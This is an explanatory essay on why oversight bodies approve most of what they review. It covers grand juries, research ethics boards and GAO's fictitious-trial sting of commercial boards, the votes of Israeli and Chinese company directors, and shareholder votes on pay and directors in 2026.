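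The case near Chicago shows how much a prosecutor can influence the result. The six defendants had protested outside an immigration facility in Broadview, a suburb. After the first refusal to indict, the prosecutor vouched for the case, spoke to jurors outside the grand jury room, excused a juror who disagreed, and then obtained an indictment. The judge who read the transcripts said she had never seen such conduct in the hundreds or thousands of others she had read. Prosecutors dropped the felony charge and then the rest of the case.

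Pirro's explanation fits some of the Washington refusals better. Dunn had admitted throwing the sandwich. Nathalie Jones, the woman accused of threatening Trump, had reportedly posted online that she was willing to kill him and then repeated the threat to Secret Service agents. Her lawyer said she meant no harm and owned no weapons. In Reid's case, a magistrate judge applying the same legal standard as the grand jurors had found probable cause after a hearing, five days before prosecutors announced the third refusal.

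Zelinsky, a former prosecutor, and Reiser, a former public defender, argue that jurors were rejecting overcharging, the use of serious federal charges for minor conduct. That explanation fits these cases, since a juror could accept every fact in Dunn's case and still think throwing a sandwich should not be a felony. Refusing to indict for that reason may be a false refusal under the probable cause standard, but Zelinsky and Reiser regard it as a proper use of the grand jury. They compare it with the refusal of colonial jurors in 1734 to indict John Peter Zenger for printing criticism of New York's governor.

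Jurors may also have become more sceptical because they no longer trusted the prosecutors. Zelinsky and Reiser suggest that earlier grand juries approved almost everything partly because they trusted prosecutors to be fair. Faruqui described a similar change in his own work in May 2025, writing that "High deference is out; trust, but verify is in." He wrote that until then he had never rejected a search warrant in more than 1,000 decisions.

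If grand jurors reacted in the same way, the government's conduct caused both the weaker cases and the change in how jurors reviewed them, so the two are not separate explanations. The old approval rate would then reflect both good screening by prosecutors and jurors' reliance on that screening. Those jurors might have approved a bad case from a prosecutor they trusted.

Weaker cases seem to explain more of the change than protest does. Judges, trial juries and the government's own lawyers rejected many of the same prosecutions, and the refusals cluster where officials had overridden normal screening. The refusals are good evidence that grand jurors can reject a case, but much weaker evidence that they would have caught bad cases before 2025, because the known refusals mostly concern events that had been in the news. Jurors had often heard about those cases outside the grand jury room, which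 is rarely true of an ordinary fraud or drug case.

Even during this period, grand juries approved cases that others had found inadequate. In January 2026 a magistrate judge in Minnesota refused to issue arrest warrants for the journalist Don Lemon and four others over a protest in a church, and nine days later a grand jury indicted all five. In another Minnesota case, prosecutors dropped charges after finding evidence that contradicted them, and two immigration agents came under investigation for possibly lying to the grand jury. Jurors who hear only the government's witnesses are unlikely to discover such a lie, just as a surveillance judge can't see what the FBI has left out.

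The misconduct in the Broadview case has led to a wider review of approved indictments, reportedly covering more than 1,000 earlier grand jury presentations. Chicago's federal prosecutors have also announced reforms to their grand jury work, which Sidley's *U.S. Attorney’s Office in Chicago Announces Reforms For Grand Jury Proceedings* describes. The review could show how often prosecutors behaved improperly in cases that attracted no publicity, but the reviewers would also have to reassess the evidence to learn how many of the indictments lacked probable cause.

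## Research ethics boards

In the United States, most medical studies on people can't start until an institutional review board, or IRB, has approved them. Congress made these boards a condition of federal research grants in 1974, soon after the press revealed that the Public Health Service had never offered penicillin to the black men with syphilis it was studying at Tuskegee, Alabama. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires board approval for trials of the drugs and medical devices it regulates, including trials without federal funding.

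*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, explains what the boards do. Researchers submit a protocol describing what they plan to do and to whom. A board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist. They must be satisfied that the study minimises risks, selects participants fairly and tells them enough to decide whether to take part. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the benefits and to the knowledge the study may produce.

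The board can approve the protocol, require changes or disapprove it. It can also defer its decision until the researchers supply missing information.

There are three levels of review. Some low-risk work, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt, although the researcher is not supposed to decide this. Other studies with minimal risk get an expedited review by one experienced board member. All riskier studies go to a meeting of the full board, which must review them again at least once a year while they continue.

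Under the federal rules, a member who conducts an expedited review can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can disapprove it. A board that includes expedited reviews in its approval rate will therefore tend to report a higher figure than one that counts only the studies it discussed at a meeting.

### Why boards rarely refuse

Most faults in a protocol can be fixed. If a consent form leaves out a side effect, the board can ask the researchers to add it, and rejecting the whole study would gain nothing. The FISA court also gets applications changed before it rules, but an ethics board's request for changes is itself a routine formal decision.

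A hypothetical full board reviews 1,000 studies. It approves 200 as written, sends back 750 for changes and refuses 50. The researchers revise 720 of the returned studies, which the board then approves, and abandon the other 30. The board has approved 20 percent at first review and 92 percent in the end, or 95 percent of those that reached a final decision. If 40 of the refused studies are later improved and approved, 96 percent of the original studies eventually go ahead.

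The federal government's registry of boards can't supply the actual figures, because it records the approximate number of active protocols each board has but not how many the board approved immediately, sent back or refused. The protocol counts are also unreliable. GAO found that 96 organizations, with 301 boards in total, had each reported the same number of protocols for all their boards. Officials at one organization said they had added up the protocols of all eight of its boards and entered the total for each one.

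### What boards ask researchers to change

A high rate of revision would be good evidence of careful review if the changes made studies safer, but some evidence suggests that boards concentrate on the consent form instead. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, cites an earlier GAO report (1996) that found that some boards often looked mainly at consent forms and spent only one or two minutes on each review, even less time than the typical Utah judge spends on a search warrant.

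Consent forms matter. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas after 22 days of fever, diarrhoea and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them. With a better form, he might have refused to take part or left the trial earlier. But simpler wording does not make a trial acceptable if it is too dangerous to run.

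Boards also differ in how closely they examine a study's science. At many institutions, the wider research protection programme is responsible for judging scientific merit, and a separate committee may do this. GAO cites research suggesting that university boards sometimes try to improve a study's design, whereas others ask only whether the study as written will harm anyone.

This division of labour is reasonable if someone else has checked the science. However, a board can't entirely avoid judging the science itself, because it has to weigh the risks against the knowledge the study may produce. If the design is too poor to produce any, even a small risk is hard to justify. A company that sends its protocol straight to a commercial board may have no scientific committee of its own, and each reviewer may then assume that another has checked the design.

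### A trial that did not exist

In 2008 GAO ran a seeded test of three commercial boards at the request of a House subcommittee. Its investigators, who had no medical expertise, made up Adhesiabloc, a gel for women recovering from surgery. It was meant to reduce adhesions, the bands of scar tissue that can form inside the abdomen after an operation.

The protocol called for someone other than the surgeon to pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen while the surgeon was out of the room. It identified only 2.5 percent of the gel's contents. It mentioned animal tests but gave no results, and it did not say who made the gel, which hospitals would take part or who would remove tissue samples later. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices.

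The company behind the trial was also fictitious. Its address was a mailbox, and its chief researcher had a forged CV and a forged Virginia medical licence dated 1990. Virginia doctors must renew their licences every two years, so even a real licence with that date would have expired.

Kutz, who ran GAO's undercover investigations, did not name the boards in his written testimony. However, the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), identifies them.

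| Board | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | A consent form that a fifth-grader could read | Approved, 7 votes to 0 |
| Fox | Results of the animal tests, sterility of the gel | Manager did not send it to the board |
| Argus | The gel's maker, the hospitals, a diagram of the incisions | Board voted unanimously to reject it |

The manager at Fox called the protocol "awful" and worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. An Argus board member said it was the riskiest thing he had ever seen there. GAO's investigators didn't know enough to answer the companies' questions, so GAO withdrew the protocol from both. The protocol never reached Fox's board, so Fox's response would not appear in a count of board votes. If a company's staff are good enough to stop the worst submissions this way, the company can still report that its board approves everything.

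At Coast, the doctor mainly responsible for the review told his colleagues that the gel was "probably very safe". GAO had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared it for sale. The doctor wondered whether this was true, but wrote that the answer would not change his recommendation. Nobody checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of the gel, or asked for the animal results. The board's chair later told the subcommittee's investigators that she had relied on the doctor's advice and voted for the study without reading the whole protocol.

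Coast's board first approved the study on the condition that the applicants simplify the consent form, and gave final approval a week later, after they had done so. In statistics like the surveillance court's, this revision would look like a sign that the reviewer had challenged the application, although it did nothing to make the gel safer.

### Coast's defence

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told the subcommittee that GAO had committed an elaborate fraud against an innocent company. He said that the regulations did not require boards to check that a doctor was licensed or that a company existed, and that Coast had never received a fraudulent study before. He also produced a toxicology report that found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But Coast had obtained the report the day before the hearing, and its author could not have known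 what most of the gel contained.

Dueber had a better point about the forged documents. Fox and Argus caught the visible defects, but none of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, although the date on the licence should have prompted a question. Evidently, the good reviewers were no better than the bad one at checking credentials.

Coast may have faced a slightly harder test than the other boards. Kutz testified that GAO gave the false FDA clearance to "the one IRB", which suggests that the others did not receive it. This doesn't excuse Coast much, because its main reviewer said he would have approved the gel without the clearance.

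Joanne Less of the FDA told the subcommittee that the trial could not lawfully have begun on Coast's approval alone, because a device that poses a significant risk also needs the FDA's permission. That requirement would probably have stopped an honest company that had misjudged its product. It is weaker against a company willing to forge a clearance, because the FDA relies on companies to apply, and Less acknowledged that the agency would not necessarily know if one failed to report.

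### The approving board's record

Edward Markey, a member of the subcommittee, said that the board had approved all 356 protocols in Coast's own documents, which covered five years. Seven members voted each time, and only one of the 2,492 votes was against. Dueber disputed the count, saying that Coast had approved more studies and that later audits had overturned some of its approvals. He promised to send a full list.

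If Markey's figures are right, Coast approved any unacceptable protocol that reached a vote in those years. If 2 percent of the protocols it voted on were unacceptable, it would have approved about seven of them. The figures don't show how many protocols its staff turned away before a vote, or whether the board improved the ones it approved.

Good applications are a weaker explanation for the lack of dissent. If each member had independently voted against 1 percent of protocols, there would have been about 25 dissenting votes instead of one. Members discuss a protocol before they vote, so their votes are not independent, and a colleague's answer may satisfy a member who has doubts. In at least the gel's case, though, the chair agreed with the main reviewer because she had relied on him, so the seven votes reflected far fewer than seven separate judgments.

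According to Less, the FDA's first three inspections of Coast found only minor problems. A fourth led to a warning letter in March 2008, because Coast had assigned an expedited review to someone with only a high school education. Coast sent the FDA a plan to correct this, and about seven months later its board approved the gel.

Coast rescinded its approval in March 2009, after the subcommittee asked for its files. A team of Coast staff took three or four hours to establish that the company, the licence and the phone numbers were false. In April, Coast announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

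The test is much weaker evidence about other boards. Two detections in three attempts are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 10 to 99 percent. GAO also chose companies whose paperwork looked less demanding than their competitors', so the three were not typical. Kutz told the subcommittee that he couldn't say whether his results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

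### Giving two committees the same protocol

Committees that review experiments on animals have taken part in a much larger comparison. The grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan for 50 committees to each review proposals that another institution had recently reviewed, and for about 500 individual members to rate the proposals' merits.

*Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (Plous and Herzog, 2001) found no statistical relationship between the decisions of the two committees that reviewed each protocol. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Reviewers found 61 percent of the 150 protocols hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the kind and number of animals.

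Suppose that two committees have the same detection rate s and the same false refusal rate f, that a share q of protocols is bad, and that the committees make their errors independently. The share of protocols that both refuse will then exceed what chance alone would produce by

q(1 − q)(s − f)²

If a fifth of protocols are bad, and two committees each refuse 70 percent of the bad ones and 10 percent of the good ones, each committee will refuse 22 percent overall. Both will refuse 10.6 percent of protocols, compared with 4.8 percent if their decisions were unrelated, because they are responding to the same faults. A comparison of 150 protocols would very probably have detected a relationship that strong, though it could have missed a weaker one.

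The excess disappears when s equals f, as it does for a rubber stamp. A committee with equal s and f could still refuse many protocols and look strict, but a researcher would learn from a refusal only that it was worth resubmitting.

Two differences could have weakened the relationship even if both committees were careful. They may have had different but defensible standards, with one giving more weight to pain and the other to study design. The first committee could also question a colleague it knew and would have to supervise, while the second was judging a stranger's proposal for a study. The finding does not apply directly to boards that protect people, because animal committees follow different rules.

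GAO's test was a small duplicate review of a human study, and the boards also disagreed. Kutz was most worried that two boards had thought the protocol absurdly dangerous while Coast was still defending it as safe at the hearing.

### When many hospitals join one trial

Several boards used to review the same trial when it had many sites, because each hospital normally needed its own board's approval. Agreement among the boards was not always reassuring. A trial called SUPPORT, which ran at 22 sites between 2004 and 2009, randomly assigned premature babies to lower or higher levels of oxygen within the range that doctors then accepted. The babies given less oxygen had lower rates of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died.

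The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees boards that review research funded by the health department, later examined the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham. In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent form the board had approved left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death with less oxygen. It then suspended enforcement while it decided how boards should define such risks. It published draft guidance in 2014 but had not finished the guidance by January 2023.

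The outcome of this audit, which took place after approval, shows how hard it is to tell whether a board made the right decision. If regulators need nine years or more to settle which risks a form must mention, a board could reasonably have reached a different conclusion. But if the form was inadequate, several other boards would normally have approved it too, because the study ran at 22 sites, and they would all have missed the same problem.

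Since 2020, most federally funded studies conducted at several institutions have had to use a single board, and in September 2022 the FDA proposed a similar rule for the research it regulates. Using one board avoids a great deal of repeated review, but it makes that board's mistakes matter more. If ten boards each had an even chance of spotting a serious defect and judged independently, the chance that all would miss it would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single board. The real difference is smaller because boards share training and habits. Relying on one board also makes it harder to discover which boards are lenient, because nobody else reviews the same protocol.

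### Boards paid by the people they review

A company that wants a lenient ethics board can hire one, while a police officer who wants a lenient judge has to wait for one to come on duty. Traditional boards are made up of volunteers at a university or hospital, but medical companies increasingly rely on commercial boards, according to *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a policy brief from the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures.

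GAO also tested this side of the market by inventing its own board. Its president was a three-legged dog called Trooper, and its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!". The health department registered the board without any human contact. Five real companies enquired about its services, and a sixth sent it a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround were the attraction.

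Coast had been competing on similar terms. It sent GAO's fictitious company a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study". The coupon invited customers to try another board at the same time. If they preferred the other board, Coast would destroy its files on the study. Deterrence depends largely on how much a refusal would hurt the applicant, and Coast's offer removed nearly all of that harm.

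A company that can keep trying new boards is also more likely to get a bad protocol approved. If every board would catch the protocol 70 percent of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 30 percent after one attempt, 51 percent after two and 66 percent after three. Stricter boards lose the company's business, and the most lenient one records the approval.

In 2002 the government considered requiring researchers to disclose earlier boards' decisions, so that a later board could ask why another had refused. It dropped the idea in January 2006, having found little evidence that shopping for a board was a problem. Joanne Less of the FDA explained that companies sometimes approach several boards to start sooner, and that a trial with 40 sites would overwhelm its boards with one another's reviews. Those are fair objections to sharing every decision, but they are weaker against sharing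 only refusals.

Commercial boards have since taken on a much larger share of reviews. They reviewed 25 percent of the clinical drug research in one large set of FDA data in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, when they overtook universities. The pandemic may have exaggerated the change by interrupting research at hospitals and universities. WCG and Advarra, two companies owned by private equity firms, accounted for 92 percent of the commercial boards' share in 2021, or about 44 percent of all the research in the data.

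Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed could make such boards pay less attention to harm. Some boards said they bar members from owning shares in the company, keep sales staff out of meetings, or prevent investors from seeing which protocols are under review. These rules can keep sales staff from pressuring board members, but a company whose boards reject too many protocols may still lose customers.

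University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their institutions want the grants and prestige that research brings. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those with a conflict of interest said they had voted on a protocol it affected. Some of GAO's interviewees also thought that the large commercial boards had better-trained staff and more resources. The FDA found serious violations in 7 percent of its inspections of commercial boards, compared with 4 percent of its inspections overall. This difference gives the critics some support, but it doesn't show that commercial boards approve more dangerous studies.

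### How a board can be slow and still miss bad studies

Many researchers complain instead that ethics boards are too strict. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Science Is the Thing* that American boards have entered an era of "hyper-protectionism", in which the damage to science far outweighs the protection for participants. They propose a set of principles, the Mudd Code, to restore the balance between oversight and productive research.

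The delays are substantial. GAO cites a RAND study of 263 government, hospital and university boards, which found that full reviews took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two commercial boards reported that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions reported about 18 weeks.

These figures include all the time a protocol spent in a queue, unlike Utah's warrant records, so they can't show whether the faster boards spent less time reading or were less careful. University boards often rely on unpaid members with other jobs and meet less often than commercial boards, which may meet several times a week.

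Critics of delay and critics of lax review can both be right, because the first are describing a high false refusal rate and the second a low detection rate. Suppose a board receives 1,000 studies, of which 50 are dangerous. If it returns 60 percent of the harmless studies for changes that protect nobody, and spots the danger in only 20 percent of the dangerous ones, it will delay 570 harmless studies and catch 10 dangerous ones, while the other 40 go ahead.

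If each unnecessary revision takes three weeks, that board delays researchers by 1,710 weeks in total, or 171 weeks for every dangerous study it catches. Stricter demands on the wording of consent forms would add to the delay without catching more dangerous studies. Approving harmless studies faster would catch more only if the members used the time saved to examine the dangerous ones.

Inspections may encourage boards to put too much effort into paperwork. When the FDA sent warning letters or imposed restrictions after inspections in fiscal years 2010 to 2021, the most common faults were poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board can avoid such findings by keeping better records. This resembles the earlier argument that an agency under imperfect oversight works too hard on what its overseer can see.

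Since 2019, revised federal rules have eased some of the burden by exempting more kinds of low-risk research and ending the yearly re-review of many minimal-risk studies. Morris and colleagues, writing after these changes, still thought the balance badly wrong. Exempting low-risk studies may also lower a board's approval rate without making the board stricter or better, because the protocols it still reviews are riskier.

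### Nobody measures how well boards protect people

The FDA carried out an average of 133 board inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, and OHRP about seven. The FDA reported its most serious category of violation in 4 percent of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. The figures aren't directly comparable because the FDA's excludes lesser violations. OHRP also inspected more thoroughly, sending teams of eight to ten people who read 30 to 50 studies and watched the board at work, while FDA inspectors looked at no more than three protocols.

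Even a thorough inspection mainly shows whether a board followed the regulations. GAO concluded in 2023 that neither agency had assessed how effectively boards protect participants, and that no validated measures existed for doing so. Nine of the eleven boards it interviewed collected data on their own performance, but mostly on volume, turnaround time, customer satisfaction and compliance. Accreditation is similarly limited, because assessors check a board's policies and interview its staff but don't audit its meetings or decisions.

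Injuries in approved trials are a poor indirect measure of how much a board contributes to safety. A participant can be harmed in a well-reviewed trial because the drug is new, or escape harm in a reckless one by luck. The sponsor, the hospital and the researchers also affect safety, so the board's contribution is hard to isolate.

Some experts have therefore suggested routinely giving boards mock protocols, as GAO did in its undercover operation, to see whether they notice the ethical problems. Few boards have tried it. GAO recommended that the health department and the FDA bring researchers, boards and participants together to find workable measures, and the department agreed. The department's inspector general had recommended something similar in 1998.

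Such a test can be small. With twenty flawed mock protocols, a board that catches nine in ten would miss about two, and one that catches half would miss about ten. The flaws would have to include dangerous procedures and missing safety data as well as badly written consent forms, because Coast's board might have done well on a test of consent forms alone.

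## Votes in corporate boardrooms and at shareholder meetings

Near-unanimous votes like those of Coast's board are also normal in business. Company directors vote on proposals from the managers they oversee, and shareholders elect directors and vote on executive pay. The two kinds of vote can have high approval rates for different reasons, because directors usually vote after a discussion with the chief executive in the room, while most shareholders send in their votes without meeting anyone.

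### Inside the boardroom

Outsiders rarely see how directors reach a decision. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, spanning one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and record what each participant said. Schwartz-Ziv read and classified all 2,459 items the directors discussed, some of which called for a decision while others were only updates.

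The boards voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9 percent of decisions and partly against it in another 1.5 percent, so they approved about 97.5 percent as proposed. In 99 percent of decisions, they had only one option. One chief executive chose a major business partner without asking the board, then informed the directors, and two meetings later asked them to approve the legal papers.

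The directors were more active than their votes suggest. They asked for further information or an update on 8 percent of items. On another measure, they took the initiative on 8.1 percent, by altering a proposal or drawing up their own policy. In 63 percent of meetings they did at least one of these things or did not vote with the chief executive. But each meeting covers several items, and the same was true of only 19 percent of individual items.

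Two of the companies asked their boards to approve costly early retirement plans. At one, a director asked about the cost, the chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received detailed figures but still wanted to know which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They postponed the decision to the next meeting and approved the plan after getting the answers, so a count of votes would not distinguish their decision from the first board's.

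A unanimous vote can mean that directors settled their objections beforehand or that they deferred to the chief executive, and the minutes include examples of both. Directors commonly disagreed during discussion, but those in the minority often voted with the majority anyway. In two companies, the board thought the proposed annual budget was much too large. One board made the chief executive produce a new budget with deep cuts. The other approved the original budget after the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence.

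For a board, then, catching a bad proposal takes two steps. Let n be the share of bad proposals whose faults the directors notice, and r the share of those that they go on to refuse or send back. The detection rate is

s = nr

A board that notices 80 percent of bad proposals but acts on only half of those has a detection rate of 40 percent. Better board papers and longer meetings can help directors notice more bad proposals, but they do little to make directors act if they fear a confrontation.

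Directors can also control a company without voting down proposals, by replacing the chief executive who makes them. Four of the eleven companies changed their chief executive during the year or were doing so. At least two of these departures looked voluntary from outside, but the board had forced them. In one case, directors told the chief executive several times that he was not right for the job. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution.

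The minutes leave out what directors and managers said to each other between meetings, so they probably understate how many objections the two sides settled in advance. The companies were also unusual because the government appointed their directors and paid them between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active.

### Dissent on the public record in China

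In China, researchers can see how individual directors vote. Since 2004 the stock market regulator has required listed companies to disclose the votes of their independent directors and the names and opinions of any who dissent. Independent directors are those with no material business ties to the company. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case up to 2012 in which at least one independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings.

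Independent directors dissented at an estimated 0.6 percent of board meetings. Of the proposals they disputed, 92 percent still passed, since independent directors typically hold only a third of the seats. If the average meeting considered 3.6 proposals, as a survey of Chinese companies found, only about 0.02 percent of all proposals failed after an independent director objected.

The study mainly compares directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so the proposal's quality can't explain the split. Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, and people who ran other companies were the least likely. Directors with a social tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared home province or employer, dissented less often.

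Directors in the first of the two terms that Chinese rules allow also dissented less often than those in their second. They had reason to be careful, because companies reappointed 45 percent of dissenters and 56 percent of the others. Lawyers may notice more faults than their colleagues do, but a director hoping for a second term has no obvious reason to notice fewer than one who cannot be reappointed. Jiang and colleagues also found that industry experience did not explain the difference. Some of the approving votes therefore look like deference.

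Fear can also make directors more willing to dissent. Ding and co-authors found that Chinese independent directors voted against management more often after the regulator had penalised a fellow director in their network for negligence. A penalty at one company should not make the proposals at another worse, so these directors had presumably been approving some proposals they could have opposed.

The Chinese data also contain a hint that managers filter proposals before submitting them to the board. On any given proposal, first-term directors dissented less than their second-term colleagues. But when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across companies, first-term directors were slightly more likely to dissent. They attribute this difference to managers holding back dubious proposals when directors are likely to object. The evidence is indirect, the difference across companies was weak,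 and boards differ in many other ways.

### How shareholders voted in 2026

American shareholders vote every year on at least some of the directors. Most also vote regularly on executive pay, in a non-binding "say on pay" vote that Congress made compulsory from 2011. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*, by the law firm Cooley, covers meetings held from January to June by companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 large US companies. On average, directors received 95.4 percent of the votes and pay plans received 92 percent.

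These averages are shares of votes, whereas the approval rates of judges and grand juries are shares of decisions. The share of ballot items that win a majority is a closer equivalent, and it is even higher than the average vote for directors and pay. Tonello's *2026 Proxy Season Review*, a report from the business research group The Conference Board, counted 19 failures among 2,179 pay votes. Boardroom Alpha, which tracks directors' records, found that 18 of the 8,167 director votes it had followed in 2026 received less than half support. Votes on payouts to executives in a takeover and on proposals from shareholders had very different results.

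| 2026 vote | Average support | Share winning a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Election of directors | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Annual executive pay | 92% | 99.1% |
| Payouts in a takeover | about 74% | 74% |
| Proposals from shareholders | 24% | 8% |

Directors do well partly because most elections have exactly as many candidates as seats. Tonello counted only 36 proxy contests (campaigns by dissatisfied investors against management) in the first half of the year.

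A director who fails to win majority support may also keep the seat. Under the plurality rule that many companies use, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote. In *Director Elections*, Kumar and McGowan counted 25 nominees who had failed to reach 50 percent by 15 May. Ten failed to win election because their companies required a majority, and the other 15 kept their seats. Even where a majority is required, a director who loses must usually offer to resign, but the rest of the board can decline the offer.

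Some approval rates include the votes of the people asking for approval. Since 2024, shareholders at 26 companies have been asked to approve moving the company's legal home from Delaware to Nevada or Texas, a change that often worries outside investors. They passed 88 percent of these proposals. Nearly 70 percent of the companies had a controlling shareholder or a large block of insider votes. Assuming that insiders voted all their shares for the move, Cooley estimates that only 43 percent of the other votes were in favour, and only 30 percent at controlled companies.

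### Objections settled before the meeting

Companies have months to find out what their investors will accept. Many meet large shareholders after the annual meeting, when funds are reviewing their voting policies, and ask the reasons for any opposition. The companies can then change a pay plan, explain it better or replace a director before the next vote.

Most fights over board seats end before shareholders vote. In another *2026 Proxy Season Review*, Saffari, of the consultancy Anteris Advisors, counted 98 campaigns by activist investors that concluded in 2026, only six of which reached a shareholder vote. The activists won 58 board seats, 57 by agreement with the company and one in a vote. Counting only contested votes would therefore miss nearly all the seats they won.

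Companies made similar changes before the first compulsory pay votes in 2011. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that a significant number altered their pay plans in ways that proxy advisers were known to favour. The companies wanted to avoid a negative recommendation from these firms, which advise investors how to vote. This is filtering before submission, but it may not have helped shareholders, because share prices fell on average when companies made the changes.

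The rising support for pay in 2026 therefore has two possible explanations, and firms that work with companies have put forward both. ISS-Corporate's *U.S. Proxy Season* suggests that investors were "deferring more to boards" on pay, while Saffari credits companies that consulted investors early and disclosed more. Support rose even though median chief executive pay in the S&P 500, an index of the largest companies, reached a record of about $17.5 million. That fits deference a little better, but it doesn't rule out improvement by companies, since investors also care about how pay depends on performance.

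### The same voters on different questions

Shareholders support some kinds of proposal far more than others, which suggests that they don't simply approve proposals without reading them. Their opposition to most shareholder proposals is weak evidence of this, because management usually opposes these too, and someone who always sided with management would vote the same way. Stronger evidence is that they sometimes back a shareholder proposal by a wide margin. In the first half of 2026, all eight proposals to put every director up for election each year passed, with average support of 82 percent, while proposals on workplace diversity averaged 4 percent.

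Shareholders also rejected some "golden parachutes," which are payouts that executives receive if another company takes over theirs. Shareholders cast this advisory vote when they vote on the deal. According to Saffari, a record ten of 38 such votes (26 percent) failed in 2026, and average support had fallen from about 86 percent in 2024 to about 74 percent. The *ISS Proxy Season Review* (2026), from the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), reported a failure rate of 16 percent. The two sources may have counted different companies or periods, but both rates are many times the 0.9 percent for annual pay.

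The comparison is imperfect because traders who expect a takeover to go through often buy shares in the target after the announcement, so its shareholders may differ from those of other companies. In April 2026, though, the same Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approved a $110 billion merger with Paramount and, on the same day, rejected a payout of up to $887 million for the chief executive, David Zaslav, the entertainment news site TheWrap reported. The payout included a tax reimbursement of up to $335 million and received 17.6 percent support, according to Boardroom Alpha.

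Support can also fall sharply from one year to the next at a company whose shareholders have presumably changed little. American Banker's *More Citi shareholders vote 'no' on say-on-pay* reports that Wells Fargo's pay plan won about 93 percent of votes one year and 65.5 percent the next, after the bank gave its chief executive a one-time share award.

Results like these rule out the simplest kind of rubber stamp, one that passes everything. But ISS had recommended voting against both the Warner Bros. payout and the Wells Fargo plan, so shareholders may have judged the proposals for themselves or may have followed the adviser without reading further.

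### Reading the proposals or following an adviser

Large investors vote on too many items to study each one. The fund manager Vanguard voted on 184,521 items at 13,490 companies in 2022, or more than 500 a day, according to *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025). Most institutional investors therefore buy advice, and two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have over 90 percent of the market.

Votes on pay plans differ sharply depending on what ISS recommends. Cooley found that plans ISS backed averaged 94.4 percent support in 2026, compared with 73.5 percent for those it opposed. Maister and Sparling, in *2026 Say-on-Pay Results*, looked more closely at the 36 S&P 500 companies whose pay plans ISS opposed. Support averaged about 81 percent at the third of these companies that had a controlling shareholder or concentrated ownership, and 56.9 percent at the other 24, which were widely held.

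A negative recommendation from ISS didn't usually defeat the plan, since only five pay votes failed across the S&P 500. All five involved an outsized share award, which could have led shareholders to object whatever ISS recommended. The difference in support therefore can't be used to measure how many votes ISS changed.

Malenko and Shen (2018), summarising their research for the US securities regulator, describe a way to separate the influence of the adviser ISS from the quality of the pay plan. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined pay in depth only at companies whose one-year and three-year shareholder returns were below the median for their industry. Companies just below the cutoff were much like those just above it, but their chance of a negative recommendation was 25 percent rather than 10 percent.

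If support also drops at the cutoff, the recommendations must be the cause, because nothing else about the companies changes there. Malenko and Shen estimated the effect of one negative recommendation by, in essence, dividing the drop in average support by the 15-point jump in negative recommendations. They got 25 percentage points, which implies that average support fell by just under four points at the cutoff. Support did not drop there in 2012, when ISS no longer used the rule, or in votes on directors, to which the rule had never applied, so it is unlikely that some other difference between the companies caused the drop.

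About a quarter of the votes in those years therefore depended on ISS's advice. If the same was true in 2026, that advice would account for most of the shortfall at the 24 widely held companies. Their support for pay was 34 points below the S&P 500 average, which was 90.9 percent by mid-May, according to Kumar and McGowan. ISS's advice would explain about 25 of those points, and the other nine may reflect the shareholders' own objections. But Malenko and Shen found that ISS had more influence where many institutions each held a small stake, so its share of the 34 points could be larger.

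Their estimate was also almost the same as the simple difference in support between plans that ISS backed and plans it opposed. This is surprising because, if ISS had been opposing plans that careful shareholders also disliked, the simple difference would have included those shareholders' own objections and should have been larger. Malenko and Shen infer that, if large long-term investors do their own research, their findings are unrelated to ISS's recommendations. ISS may apply general rules while these investors look at the particular company. The result resembles that for the animal research committees, whose decisions on the same protocols were unrelated to each other. It also means that a negative recommendation is weak evidence that a plan is bad.

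Retail investors barely react to ISS recommendations. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick in which ISS opposition was associated with a 51 percent difference in support among institutions and a 2 percent difference among retail investors. If the proposals had been obviously bad, retail investors should have opposed them too, unless they also voted without reading them.

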